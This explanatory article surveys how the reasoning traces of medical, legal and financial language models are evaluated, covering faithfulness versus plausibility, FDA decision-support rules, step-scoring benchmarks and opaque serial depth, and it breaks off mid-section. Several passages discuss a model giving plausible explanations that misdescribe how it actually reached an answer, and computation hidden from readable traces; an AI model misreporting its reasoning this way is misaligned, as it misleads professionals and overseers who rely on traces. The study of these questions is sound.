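# Evaluating the Reasoning Behind Specialised Language Models' Answers

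## What is judged when a specialised model explains its answer

A language model is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then writes text one word or part of a word at a time. Doctors, lawyers and financial analysts use such models for work where mistakes can have serious consequences, such as suggesting a diagnosis or predicting how a court will rule. Many models give some reasoning before or alongside the answer. The quality of that reasoning is separate from the correctness of the answer and is harder to measure.

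### Models, traces and summaries

The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) divides the material into a query, a reasoning trace and an answer. The query is the question plus any documents the model receives with it, such as a patient's notes or the facts of a lawsuit. The trace, which researchers also call a chain of thought, is the visible text in which the model works towards its answer. The answer comes at the end, sometimes in a marked box and sometimes within the last sentence.

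Evaluators often split the trace into steps and score each one. They may split it at every sentence or at every blank line. The choice matters because models format their text differently, so the same reasoning may count as one step from one model and four from another. Some researchers now use a language model to split the trace.

Evaluators use two kinds of score. Answer accuracy is the share of final answers that match the reference answer, regardless of the reasoning trace. A process score is any score given to the trace itself. Process scores are needed because, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out, a correct answer does not imply a correct trace.

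A domain-specialised model is a language model that developers have trained further on one field's material or built into a product for that field. *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers specialise models for medicine. Some train a model from scratch on biomedical text, as with PubMedBERT and BioGPT, while others continue training a general model on medical text. Either kind can then go through instruction tuning, in which the model learns to give safe and professional responses from medical examples that experts have selected.

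The "built into a product" half of the definition is broad. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical language models, counts any model that forms a core part of a clinical workflow, including GPT and Llama models not designed for medicine. This is sensible, since hospitals use them, but it means that a finding about "medical models" may be about a general model with a medical prompt.

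The text on the screen may also differ from the model's actual trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers using its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model. Newer Claude models return an empty field unless the developer asks for the summary, and on several of them, requests to reveal the internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. OpenAI bills customers for the raw reasoning text of its reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but does not return it.

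So a clinician whose software runs on one of these models sees at best a summary of its reasoning, or else an explanation that the model wrote as part of its answer. Someone who scores the summary is scoring both the model that reasoned and the one that summarised. If a drug interaction is missing from the summary, a reader outside the company cannot tell which model left it out. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do not have this problem, because whoever runs the model can read everything it writes.

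### Why professions ask for reasons

A doctor who receives a diagnosis without reasons can do little except accept or ignore it. Reasons let the doctor find where they disagree with the model and work out why, and *Critique of impure reason* rests much of its case on this. The need is even plainer for lawyers, who must put an argument to a court and can't get one from a prediction alone.

In the United States, whether a model's reasons can be reviewed also has legal consequences. In 2016 Congress excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets that exclusion in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026, replacing one that was three weeks old.

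Software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as those from a heart monitor. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and practice guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, not replace it. And it must enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device, and the FDA's device rules can apply to it.

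For the fourth criterion the FDA recommends a good deal of paperwork:

- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, at a level that suits the intended user
- a description of the data behind it, so that a doctor can judge whether those patients resemble their own
- the results of clinical studies that tested it
- in the output itself, relevant facts about the patient, including input values that are missing or look wrong.

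The agency adds that it helps a professional to see how the logic applied to the individual patient, for instance how the patient's data match the criteria in a guideline. It wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first, to avoid overload, and notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether users can review the basis for an answer.

Even an excellent trace is no safeguard if nobody has time to read it. The FDA does not consider software for urgent, critical decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably has no time to review anything. It is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's suggestions, which gets worse under pressure.

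Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026), a law firm's note on the January changes, describes the transparency requirement as softer than in the 2022 version, because a summary of the general approach now only has to be sufficient for the intended user to understand the basis. The recommendations are not binding, and a developer may choose another route if it leads to independent review.

Most of what the FDA lists is information about the software in general, so a printed trace helps only with the part about the individual patient. More importantly, the basis given for a recommendation can be reviewable without being a true account of how the model arrived at it. For example, a doctor can check a recommended antibiotic against the guideline even if the model picked it for some other reason. The FDA's test concerns the doctor's ability to check, so a model could pass it with an explanation that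 misdescribes how the model works.

The guidance does not settle what generative models in particular should have to show. In August the FDA (2026) opened a consultation on devices that use them, with comments due by 19 October. The accompanying paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is for discussion only and does not change policy.

The European Union's AI Act has related requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk, and these too are defined in terms of the person reading the output. According to *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026), Article 13 requires outputs that the intended users can interpret, and Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's capabilities and limits.

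### A constructed insurance case

The rest of the discussion uses the constructed example below, in which no model wrote either trace. The example simplifies a Korean dispute that Lee, On and colleagues discuss in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025).

A life insurance policy pays for death by an accident that is sudden, fortuitous (happening by chance) and external (caused by something outside the body, not by an existing illness). A man with a history of fainting dies after a meal, with food in his airway. The insurer refuses his family's claim. The court accepts that the death was sudden and fortuitous, but it finds that illness caused the death. It dismisses the claim because the death was not external.

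Two models receive the facts, without the court's decision, and have to predict whether the insurer pays.

> **Trace A.** The policy covers a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. A man died during a meal, so the death was sudden. Nothing in the facts suggests that anyone intended the death, so it was fortuitous. He had food in his airway, and food comes from outside the body, so the cause was external. All three conditions hold, so the insurer pays.

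> **Trace B.** Claims of this kind usually fail. The insurer does not pay.

Trace A is carefully reasoned, but it omits one fact, the fainting, and reaches the wrong answer. Trace B reaches the right answer but contains no reasoning. Scored on answer accuracy, B gets full marks and A gets none, although a lawyer could correct A's argument by adding the missing fact and B has no argument to correct.

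### Four questions about a trace

A model's reasoning can be judged on at least four questions, and a trace can do well on one and badly on another.

**Is it logical?** This question has three parts. A step is grounded if the facts it uses are true and the case material supports them. It is valid if what precedes it supports it adequately by the field's standard of inference. It is coherent if the trace has already introduced everything the step relies on. If Trace A had opened with "the third condition also holds", before naming any conditions, that step would have been incoherent even though a patient reader could reconstruct it.

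The clause about the field's standard is there because professional reasoning is seldom strict deduction. Peng and colleagues describe diagnosis as abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation for what one observes. Such a conclusion is always open to revision. The court reasons this way when it moves from a history of fainting to illness as the cause of death. Trace A's conclusion that food in the airway was the cause is also abductive, and it is a fair inference from the facts used in the trace. The history of fainting undermines that conclusion, but the trace does not mention it. One could class this as a logical fault. Here it counts as an omission because each step of Trace A has adequate support in what comes before it.

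**Is it deep?** Depth here means the share of an expert's required considerations that the trace covers. To measure it, evaluators need a reference rationale, which is a list of reasoning points written by experts or drawn from a court's judgment. Suppose the list for this case has four points: sudden, fortuitous, external, and the fainting as a rival cause of death. Trace B covers none of them. Trace A covers three, so it scores three quarters even though the point it misses decides the case.

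A sound trace is grounded and valid, and it covers what the case requires. Trace A is grounded and valid but omits something the case requires, so it is not sound. Trace B can hardly be assessed, because its one general statement about such claims has no support in the facts, whether or not the statement is true.

**Legibility** is how easily the intended reader can follow and check a trace. Trace B is easy to follow because it contains so little, but the reader would need statistics on past claims to check it. Trace A takes longer to read. A lawyer can check each line of it against the file, though the dead man's family might not understand the word "fortuitous".

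Faithfulness is how accurately a trace represents the process that produced the answer. It cannot be judged from the text alone. The model behind Trace A may have used the three conditions to reach its answer, or it may have favoured payment as soon as "meal" and "airway" appeared together and listed the conditions without using them. Trace B could be the more faithful of the two. If its model predicts dismissal because most such claims fail, its one sentence of reasoning describes exactly what the model did, but still doesn't help the lawyer.

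### Plausible is not the same as faithful

The last two questions are the easiest to confuse, because a trace that reads well seems to show how the model reasoned. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about software that processes language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the distinction that most later work relies on, between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states more explicitly that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right, and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Trace A, for example, would convince many readers but is wrong, and we do not know whether it is faithful.

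Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an implausible one would at least have made the judge suspicious.

From this they draw rules for evaluation that many studies of traces break. People should not rate faithfulness, because they cannot see it. Anyone who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human ratings measure plausibility instead. Comparing an explanation with an expert's own reasons has the same problem, because it shows whether the model gave the reasons it *should* have had. If a model reached a wrong answer through bad reasoning, a faithful explanation ought to look bad.

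An explanation can help people make better decisions without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a system explains its answers by highlighting random content words in the input when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Their decisions improve even though the highlights never show how the system reached its answers.

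The same authors concede that no explanation short enough to read can be completely faithful. It is an approximation, so it loses information and will misrepresent what the model did on some input. Since every method eventually fails an all-or-nothing standard, they propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) adopts both the distinction and the graded view, and insists that a check on an explanation must be capable of refuting it.

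These points may not carry over fully to traces. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote before printed reasoning became common, and had in mind explanations such as highlighted words, or a justification written by a separate component after the model has made its decision. A trace that precedes the answer is different because the model generates the answer with that text as input, so the trace could help produce it. It need not, and researchers disagree about whether traces explain anything. But the possibility makes faithfulness a question for experiment in each case, whereas there was little reason to expect it of an after-the-fact justification.

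### Words that change meaning between papers

Research papers use some of these terms in other senses, and "faithful" is the most confusing. Lee and Hockenmaier found that it most commonly means consistency between the text and the query or the previous steps, which combines groundedness and validity as defined above. Others use it to mean accuracy about the model's internal process, which is its only sense here. The evaluation tool that Lucas and colleagues built calculates a "faithfulness" score by breaking a response into separate claims and checking each against the documents the system retrieved, so this score also measures groundedness. A product that scores 95% on such a metric may be excellent at sticking to its sources, but a reader could not tell from the score why it gave its answers.

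Researchers also use many words for one idea. Jacovi and Goldberg list "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy", "trustworthy" and "accountability" among the terms used for roughly what they call faithfulness. Calling a model "interpretable" often implies faithfulness that no one has tested, and they advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs proof. *Critique of impure reason* defines reasoning behaviour as the flow of logic in a system that leads to its conclusion, and treats understanding it as equivalent to explainable AI. That is reasonable if one has observed the flow of logic, but anyone who has read only the trace is assuming that it reflects that flow.

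The safest way to tell what a study measured is to look at what the researchers did, not the label they used. Comparing the trace with source documents measures groundedness, and asking people whether the trace is convincing measures plausibility. A perturbation test, which edits the question or the trace and observes what happens to the trace and the answer, at least provides evidence relevant to faithfulness.

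Whether an explanation is transparent also depends on who reads it. Lucas and colleagues argue that transparency is a relation between information and its audience. In their example, an engineer can read a model's raw probabilities for each word and see where it was unsure, but the same numbers are useless to a compliance officer who has to certify that the model does not invent medical claims.

The insurance case has several such audiences. The insurer's lawyer wants the three conditions and the medical history, in terms that will stand up in court. The family wants a plain explanation of why a man who died with food in his airway did not die in an accident. A developer who wants to know whether the fainting affected the model's answer would learn little from either explanation and would do better to remove the fainting from the facts and run the model again.

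## Whether the reasoning is logical

### Groundedness, validity and coherence as things to measure

Evaluators usually judge whether a trace is logical by checking each step for groundedness, validity and coherence. In the insurance case, "The man had no history of illness" would be ungrounded, because the file records his fainting. "He died during a meal, so somebody poisoned him" starts from a true fact but is invalid.

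These faults can occur separately. Lee and Hockenmaier use the example of a false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the query gives the year as 1955, the statement is ungrounded. If the trace has said only that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the statement is invalid, because he would have died in 1955. If the trace wrongly gives his birth year as 1889 and still says he died at 76, then 1965 follows, and the step is valid although its premise is false.

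A step can also be valid but incoherent. If someone deletes a line from the middle of a correct calculation, the next line still follows from the question, but it uses a number that no earlier line gives. Researchers have not settled how much a trace may leave out. Lee and Hockenmaier mention two teams who annotated the same science explanations and disagreed over whether an explanation had to state that a part of something is present in that thing.

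Reasoning models add another difficulty because their traces often contain false starts that the model later corrects. Most step checks were not designed for corrected errors, so they penalise the false start even if the final argument is sound.

### Why strict entailment is the wrong standard

Under the strictest definition, a reasoning step is valid only if it cannot be false when the earlier steps are true. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a system that checks this automatically. It translates each step into a formula of first-order logic, a notation for exact statements about objects and their properties. A solver program then tests whether the formula follows from what the trace has already established. The system reports steps that do not follow, that contradict earlier steps, or that it cannot translate.

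Few diagnoses would pass a test of deductive validity. A patient with a fever, a cough and a shadow on a chest X-ray probably has pneumonia, but someone with lung cancer could have all three findings.

Exceptions complicate legal reasoning. Suppose a man's insurance policy pays for accidental death and he dies in an accident. We could reasonably conclude that the insurer must pay, until we learn that the policy excludes accidents while drunk and that he was drunk. In strict deduction, a new fact cannot overturn a conclusion in this way. Case facts are also seldom stated in the words of the rule. For this reason, *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions on Chinese legal practice, gives the most weight in its scoring to the step from case facts to legal concepts.

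Valuation depends on assumptions that present facts cannot settle. A common formula values a business at next year's cash flow divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate. With a cash flow of $10 million and a discount rate of 8%, growth of 2% gives about $167 million, and growth of 3% gives $200 million. A solver can check the arithmetic in both cases, but it cannot determine which growth rate is reasonable.

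Some researchers use a looser test that accepts any step that does not contradict earlier ones. This is too weak, since the poisoning theory above would pass. Professions need a test between that and the stricter one, and applying it takes knowledge of the field. The available checks differ mainly in the source of that knowledge.

### Recomputing the steps

When reasoning is arithmetic, a program can redo it. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) presents 290 templates covering 58 financial topics. Each template is a short Python program that fills in random numbers, prints a question and works out every step of the answer. In one template, the question is how much interest a deposit earns with quarterly compounding. The solution first calculates the final balance, then subtracts the original deposit.

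Their score, ChainEval, compares a model's steps with the program's:

1. A parser splits the model's answer into steps and extracts the number that each step produces.
2. For each pair of steps, one from the model and one from the key, the program measures how similar the wording is. It multiplies that similarity by 1 if the two numbers agree within 5%, and by 0 if they do not.
3. An alignment method called dynamic time warping finds the best match between the two sequences. It keeps the steps in order but tolerates extra or merged steps.
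4. The final score is 0.9 times the alignment score plus 0.1 times the score for the final answer.

Because of the multiplication in the second stage, a well-worded step with the wrong number scores zero. ChainEval is therefore good at locating a slip in a calculation, but less good at detecting a wrong method that gives nearly the right number. For example, $4,000 at 6% for one year, compounded quarterly, earns $245.45. A model that wrongly uses simple interest gets $240, about 2% too low. Both of its steps fall within the 5% tolerance, so only a difference in wording could lower its score. Xie and colleagues chose this tolerance because auditors commonly treat smaller deviations as immaterial, which is sensible for a company's accounts but lenient for a test of reasoning.

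Scoring can also penalise correct reasoning. A model that takes a different but correct route may produce intermediate numbers that are not in the key, and lose marks for them. Even a model that takes the same route as the key loses some marks for phrasing. GPT-5-mini had the highest average of the models tested on the full benchmark, at 67%. A manual check of 200 questions found no error in 80.5% of its answers, so the score does not mean that a third of its reasoning was wrong.

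The key also needs checking. Financial experts found faults in 29 of the 290 templates, and the team corrected them. Some of the published examples of model errors are still doubtful. In one, GPT-5-mini follows the usual convention and calculates a change as the new value minus the original, but this counts as a sign error because the key subtracts the new value from the original. In another, the model multiplies 3,592,610.3 by 1.8632 and gets $6,693,751.51, which Xie and colleagues list as incorrect multiplication. The product is correct to the cent, so any error must be in an earlier figure.

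To validate the score, experts rated 100 responses, from five models answering the same 20 questions. They marked each response out of five, once for its reasoning and once for its answer. The two sets of marks had a rank correlation above 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, so the experts seldom separated good reasoning from a good answer. ChainEval had a correlation of 0.655 with their marks for reasoning, compared with 0.469 for the best measure based on overlapping words. The team had chosen the 0.9 and 0.1 weights to maximise agreement with human ratings, so 0.655 may somewhat overstate how well ChainEval matches expert judgement.

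The templates supply every input and require a single number, so they don't test the hard part of valuation, choosing the assumptions. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out qualitative judgements such as risk assessment.

### Applying the field's own decision rules

Some professional judgements follow written rules even though they involve no arithmetic. One example is assessing a clinical trial's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a standard tool for this. Assessors answer 22 factual questions in five areas, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. A decision map turns the answers in each area into a verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall verdict is generally the worst of the five.

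*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used these rules to test ten models on 626 assessments. Each model answered the questions and gave its own verdicts. The researchers then applied Cochrane's map to the model's answers to check whether its verdicts followed from them. This needs no expert opinion about the trial, because it compares the model's verdicts only with its own answers.

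Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It was right about whether to answer or skip a conditional question 98.9% of the time, its verdict on an area followed from its own answers 87.6% of the time, and its overall verdict nearly always followed from the five areas. Yet only 45.1% of its assessments were consistent from beginning to end. Most of this drop is ordinary multiplication, though Huang and colleagues call it a catastrophic compounding of errors. Multiplying its consistency rates in the five areas gives about 47%, close to the 46.8% of assessments in which all five were consistent. The area covering departures from the planned treatment, which has a complicated decision map, accounts for most of the drop, with a consistency rate of 58%.

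The researchers also compared both kinds of verdict with the human reviewers' verdicts. The table gives the share that matched, first for verdicts derived by rule from the model's answers, then for verdicts the model gave directly.

| Model and area | Derived by rule | Given directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, measurement of the outcome | 83.2% | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all areas | 57.7% | 36.8% |
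| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all areas | 70.8% | 67.9% |
| GPT 5.1, all areas | 55.5% | 55.4% |
| GPT 5.1, departures from planned treatment | 45.7% | 65.0% |

Llama's answers to the detailed questions were much better than the verdicts it gave alongside them. A hospital library using that model would do well to ignore its verdicts and apply the map to its answers instead. With GPT 5.1, the same policy would make the verdicts worse in one area. It is not certain which area, because the paper's discussion describes a drop in a different one, where its table shows a gain. GPT 5.1's answers did not support its verdict where the drop occurred, perhaps because it answered the detailed questions badly but judged the trial well as a whole, or because it picked up something that the questions miss.

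This check detects conclusions that do not follow from the model's own findings, but it does not test whether those findings are true. A model that misreads the trial and then applies the map correctly is still scored as fully consistent. The check can also be stricter than Cochrane's tool, which allows an overall verdict of high risk when several areas raise some concerns. In one published case, Gemini 3.1 Pro found some concerns in four areas and rated the trial high risk overall, which Huang and colleagues count as a severe violation.

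The paper tests groundedness separately, on 1,048 items from an older version of the tool that required reviewers to quote their evidence. The model has to pick the sentences that support its verdict, and its score is the number of sentences that both it and the expert chose, divided by the number that either chose. A score below 0.8 counts as weak evidence. Depending on the model, between 32% and 48% of all predictions were right but poorly supported, which the paper calls "blind guesses".

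The label "blind guess" is too harsh. If the expert chose one sentence and the model chose that sentence plus another, the score is 0.5 and the answer counts as a blind guess. In a published example about missing outcome data, the expert's sentence gives the number of patients recruited, while one of the model's sentences explains how the researchers dealt with missing data. The overlap is zero, though the model's choice looks at least as relevant. The test measures agreement with one expert's selection, which is only a rough guide to whether the text supports the verdict.

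### Crediting steps in order

Most legal problems have no decision map, but lawyers still expect some questions to come before others. Shi and colleagues build this order into their marking of 750 case analyses. Legal experts write a reference answer and a marking scheme for each case, and a language model applies the scheme. Each step of reasoning is worth 10 points, whatever the conclusion. Where the order matters, a response earns the points only if it takes the steps in the right order.

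One case concerns the copyright in images that a designer made with an AI image generator. The response must establish that the images are works protected by copyright law before addressing whether the defendants copied them, because copying unprotected images would not infringe copyright. In other cases, the steps can come in any order. For example, a Chinese court will accept a civil claim only if it meets four conditions, but a response may discuss them in any order.

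Marks of this kind help identify answers that jump to the right conclusion, and they give credit for good work that ends in the wrong one. In one example, a couple divorced on paper, went on living together and then fell out over lottery winnings. A response correctly concluded that each owned half. A judge without the marking scheme gave it 76.5 points out of 80, while a judge with the scheme gave it 49. The second judge deducted 15 points for missing statutes, 10 for missing facts and 6 for reasoning, so most of the lost points were for omissions rather than faulty logic.

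Shi and colleagues tested 24 models from 2024 and 2025. The best score for reasoning in these case analyses was 65.5%, by Claude Opus 4.5. Leading models scored roughly 6 to 8% lower on reasoning where the order mattered. They may struggle with steps that depend on each other, as Shi and colleagues believe, but the scoring rule could also explain some of the gap, because those are the only cases where a correct step in the wrong place gets no points. Misplacing a step makes the reasoning less coherent, but the step itself may still be valid. The scheme also depends on its writers having foreseen every good argument, so a lawyer who won the copyright case on a ground that nobody listed would get few points for reasoning.

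### Entailment models and trained step scorers

Writing a marking scheme for every case is slow, so researchers have looked for models that can judge steps without one. The simplest are entailment models, which take two passages and estimate whether the second follows from the first. They are useful for comparing a claim with a source. Lee and Hockenmaier report a test on everyday-knowledge questions in which an off-the-shelf entailment model did well on groundedness but scored more than 10 points below general language models on validity. Those language models date from 2023 or earlier, and the gap may well be wider with current ones.

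A process reward model is trained on examples to score each step of reasoning. Developers first used these models mainly for mathematics, where a bad step is usually a wrong one. Clinical reasoning can fail in other ways, such as by ignoring an allergy. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 6,500 medical questions with correct reasoning and used language models to insert 14 types of error into copies of that reasoning. The errors include invented test results, reversed cause and effect, missing safety checks and missing steps that later ones depend on. Physicians then reviewed the results.

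In one example, the altered trace includes an invented result for AFP, a protein that some tumours release into the blood. Later steps rely on this result, but the trace still ends with the correct diagnosis.

The main measure averages two scores, one for finding bad steps and one for recognising good ones. GPT-5.4, the best of 20 general and medical models prompted to act as critics, reached 75.4%. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reached 86.6% after training on similar examples. Scorers trained on mathematics missed most of the clinical errors. The comparison favours the trained model because the errors it was trained on came from the same process as the test errors. Mistakes that models make on their own may look different.

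Even the trained scorer failed to detect nearly half of the missing prerequisite steps and about a third of the missing safety checks. Omissions are harder to detect than errors such as an invented test result, which the scorer can mark in the text. To detect a missing allergy check, the scorer has to infer from a later step that the check was needed. Training examples of these errors raised detection by 20 points for missing safety checks and by 7 points for missing prerequisites.

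A scorer also needs up-to-date knowledge, because a logical sentence can still contain a wrong dose. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reliable checking in medicine has to draw on authoritative clinical evidence. *FaithMed* (2026) describes a scorer that applies different criteria at different stages of evidence-based medicine. It judges the first step on how well it frames the question and a search on how well it gathers evidence. Once the model has found evidence, the scorer also judges how critically the model appraises it and how well the model applies it to the patient. This is closer to how doctors assess each other's reasoning than a single general test of whether a step follows logically.

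*MAPLE* (2026) scores a whole trace by its lowest step score, because a single bad step can invalidate a medical conclusion. With an average, a trace with one dangerous step and nine harmless ones could still score well. However, using the lowest score means that a trace can score badly for an error the model notices and corrects, while a trace with no bad steps scores well regardless of what it omits.

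### Traces A and B under these checks

Here are the steps of both insurance traces. None of them is incoherent, so the table covers groundedness and two standards of validity.

| Step | Grounded | Valid by strict entailment | Valid for a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: he died during a meal, so the death was sudden | Yes | No | Yes |
| A: nothing suggests intent, so it was fortuitous | Yes | No | Yes |
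| A: food comes from outside the body, so the cause was external | Yes | No | Yes, on the facts used |
| A: all three conditions hold, so the insurer pays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: claims of this kind usually fail | No | Nothing to derive | Nothing to derive |
| B: the insurer does not pay | Nothing to check | No | Only as a forecast |

Strict entailment rejects three steps of Trace A, including two whose conclusions the court shared. It would also reject the court's own inference that a history of fainting pointed to death by illness. Because this test fails both the winning and the losing argument, it doesn't help find what went wrong.

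The looser checks have the opposite problem, because they find no fault in Trace A. The trace contains nothing to recompute. If the policy's three conditions serve as decision rules, three yes answers lead to payment, so the trace is consistent. A marking scheme that lists only those three conditions gives full credit for reasoning, since they can come in any order. Scoring the trace by its worst step does not help either, because no step is bad.

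A trained scorer is most likely to catch the fault in Trace A if it reads the facts of the case alongside the trace. It could then flag the "external" step for leaving out the fainting. But this is an error of omission, the kind that Zheng and colleagues' scorer missed most often. To catch it reliably, the evaluator has to know beforehand that a history of fainting bears on whether the cause was external, and include that in the list of points the trace must cover.

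## Whether the reasoning is deep

Coverage of an expert's list of points is only one meaning of depth. Researchers also use the word for three other things:

- the length of the trace, usually in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes
- the number of dependent steps, meaning the longest chain in which each step relies on the one before
- opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of computation that a model can carry out without writing anything readable.

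### What a professional reader wants

A lawyer reading a memo on the insurance claim mainly wants to know whether it covers everything that could decide the case. Length by itself only takes up the reader's time, and the right number of dependent steps varies with the problem. A tax calculation may need a dozen in a row, but the insurance case needs about three, and an argument with six would be no better.

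Two more constructed traces put this to the test. A busy specialist might write the following:

> **Trace C.** He had a history of fainting, so illness probably caused his death. The death was therefore not external, and the insurer does not pay.

Trace D is simply Trace A written out five times in different words.

Trace C has 24 words and Trace D has about 300, but a lawyer would prefer C because it addresses the fainting, which decides the case. C's argument is also complete, because the claim fails if any one of the policy's three conditions fails. Trace D repeatedly goes over the three conditions and never addresses the fainting.

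Simply counting the points covered gives the wrong result here, though. Of the four points the expert listed for this case, Trace D covers three and Trace C only two (external and the illness). Readers care about coverage, but mostly of the points that decide the case, and the published measures tend to count all points equally.

### Computation that leaves no text

Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. In one pass, a transformer can do many operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. For a longer sequence, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, so the trace is a sensible place to look for reasoning. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, break the computation into basic operations, such as adding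 two numbers, and look for the longest path that does not pass through anything a person can read. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds ranging from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. If a model fed its internal state back into itself instead of text, this path would grow longer with every round. If it had a memory that stored unreadable states, the path's length would have no fixed limit.

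A model's measured opaque serial depth depends on what text counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count text as readable if the model learned to write it from human material and still uses it as text, even if later training has made it hard to follow. By this standard, depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applies the measure to a model that drafts many tokens at once, then revises them. It concludes that this model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but that future designs might not.

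Opaque serial depth is a property of a model's design, so it would be the same for all four insurance traces if one model had written them. It helps someone decide how far to rely on traces in general, but it doesn't help a lawyer choose between Trace A and Trace C.

### Length is a poor guide

In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) gave the same 162 clinical cases to DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. When the models had to answer in their own words, Gemini averaged 4.4 reasoning steps and was right 88.9% of the time. DeepSeek averaged more than twice as many steps (the paper gives 13.1 in its abstract and 10.7 in a table) and was right 80.9% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the cases, one of DeepSeek's wrong answers ran to 56 steps that contradicted each other.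 Another kept restating the case over 31 steps without narrowing down the diagnosis.

This does not show that length caused the harm. The models came out ten months apart and differ in many ways besides how much they write. Even within one model, long traces are associated with wrong answers partly because models write more on hard questions.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, avoided that problem by comparing attempts that followed the same plan. They had 25 models attempt the same maths problems many times, then paired short attempts with ones that shared their plan but were at least 1.5 times as long. Before the pairing, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 for one small model, Qwen3-4B. The link nearly disappeared once the plan was held fixed. Across 13 reasoning models, the longer attempt was right about half a percentage point less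 often, but for a group of smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, it was right about two points more often.

They also labelled the purpose of the extra words. Restating and elaborating made no difference, but checking, such as substituting an answer back into the problem, was more common when the longer attempt won. In law or medicine, a longer trace might help by bringing in another issue, but it would then have a different plan, so these results aren't evidence against that benefit.

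The length of written reasoning is also a weak sign of how many dependent steps a problem needs. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorts maths problems by their number of equations, as a stand-in for steps. Without written reasoning, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 45.5% of the problems with one equation and 15.4% of those with seven or more. With written reasoning, it solved between 82% and 88% regardless of the number of equations. Writing clearly helps with long chains of steps, but the average trace grew only from 558 tokens to 839, and the rank correlation between the number of equations and the number of tokens was 0.22.

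Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, measure the chain directly. They use language models to turn traces from logic puzzles into graphs, with an arrow from each premise to the claim it supports. The depth of a graph is its longest path. They also calculate how focused the reasoning is:

η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C\*|)

Here |V| is the number of claims in the trace, and |C\*| is the smallest number of claims that can state the solution. H is an entropy, which rises as the reasoning spreads over more claims. A score near 1 means the trace concentrates on the claims needed for the solution, as Trace C does.

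This score had practically no correlation with token count (−0.05), and the extra tokens in longer traces were mostly checking. Chain length had a correlation of −0.26 with the share of correct claims, probably because harder puzzles need longer chains. The method would be difficult to use on a lawsuit, which lacks the exact rules that let a program check each claim about a puzzle. Even with puzzles, a manual inspection of 200 extracted inferences found only 75.5% fully correct.

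Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, look inside the network to see at which layer the model's prediction for each token settles. They call a token deep-thinking if its prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers. On maths and science questions, the share of these tokens had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the total number of tokens. Both figures come from sorting answers into five groups and averaging each group, which makes the relationship look much stronger than it is for single answers. The measure also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of the closed models don't have.

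Training a model to write more does not seem to make it use more of its layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compares models trained on DeepSeek R1's long traces with the models they started from, and finds no significant difference in effective depth. According to *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026), the best length for a chain of thought may even shrink as models improve, which is consistent with a specialist being able to settle a claim in two sentences.

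### Counting the points covered

The basic formula for coverage is simple. For each case, divide the number of reference points that the trace matches by the number of reference points, then average the results over all cases:

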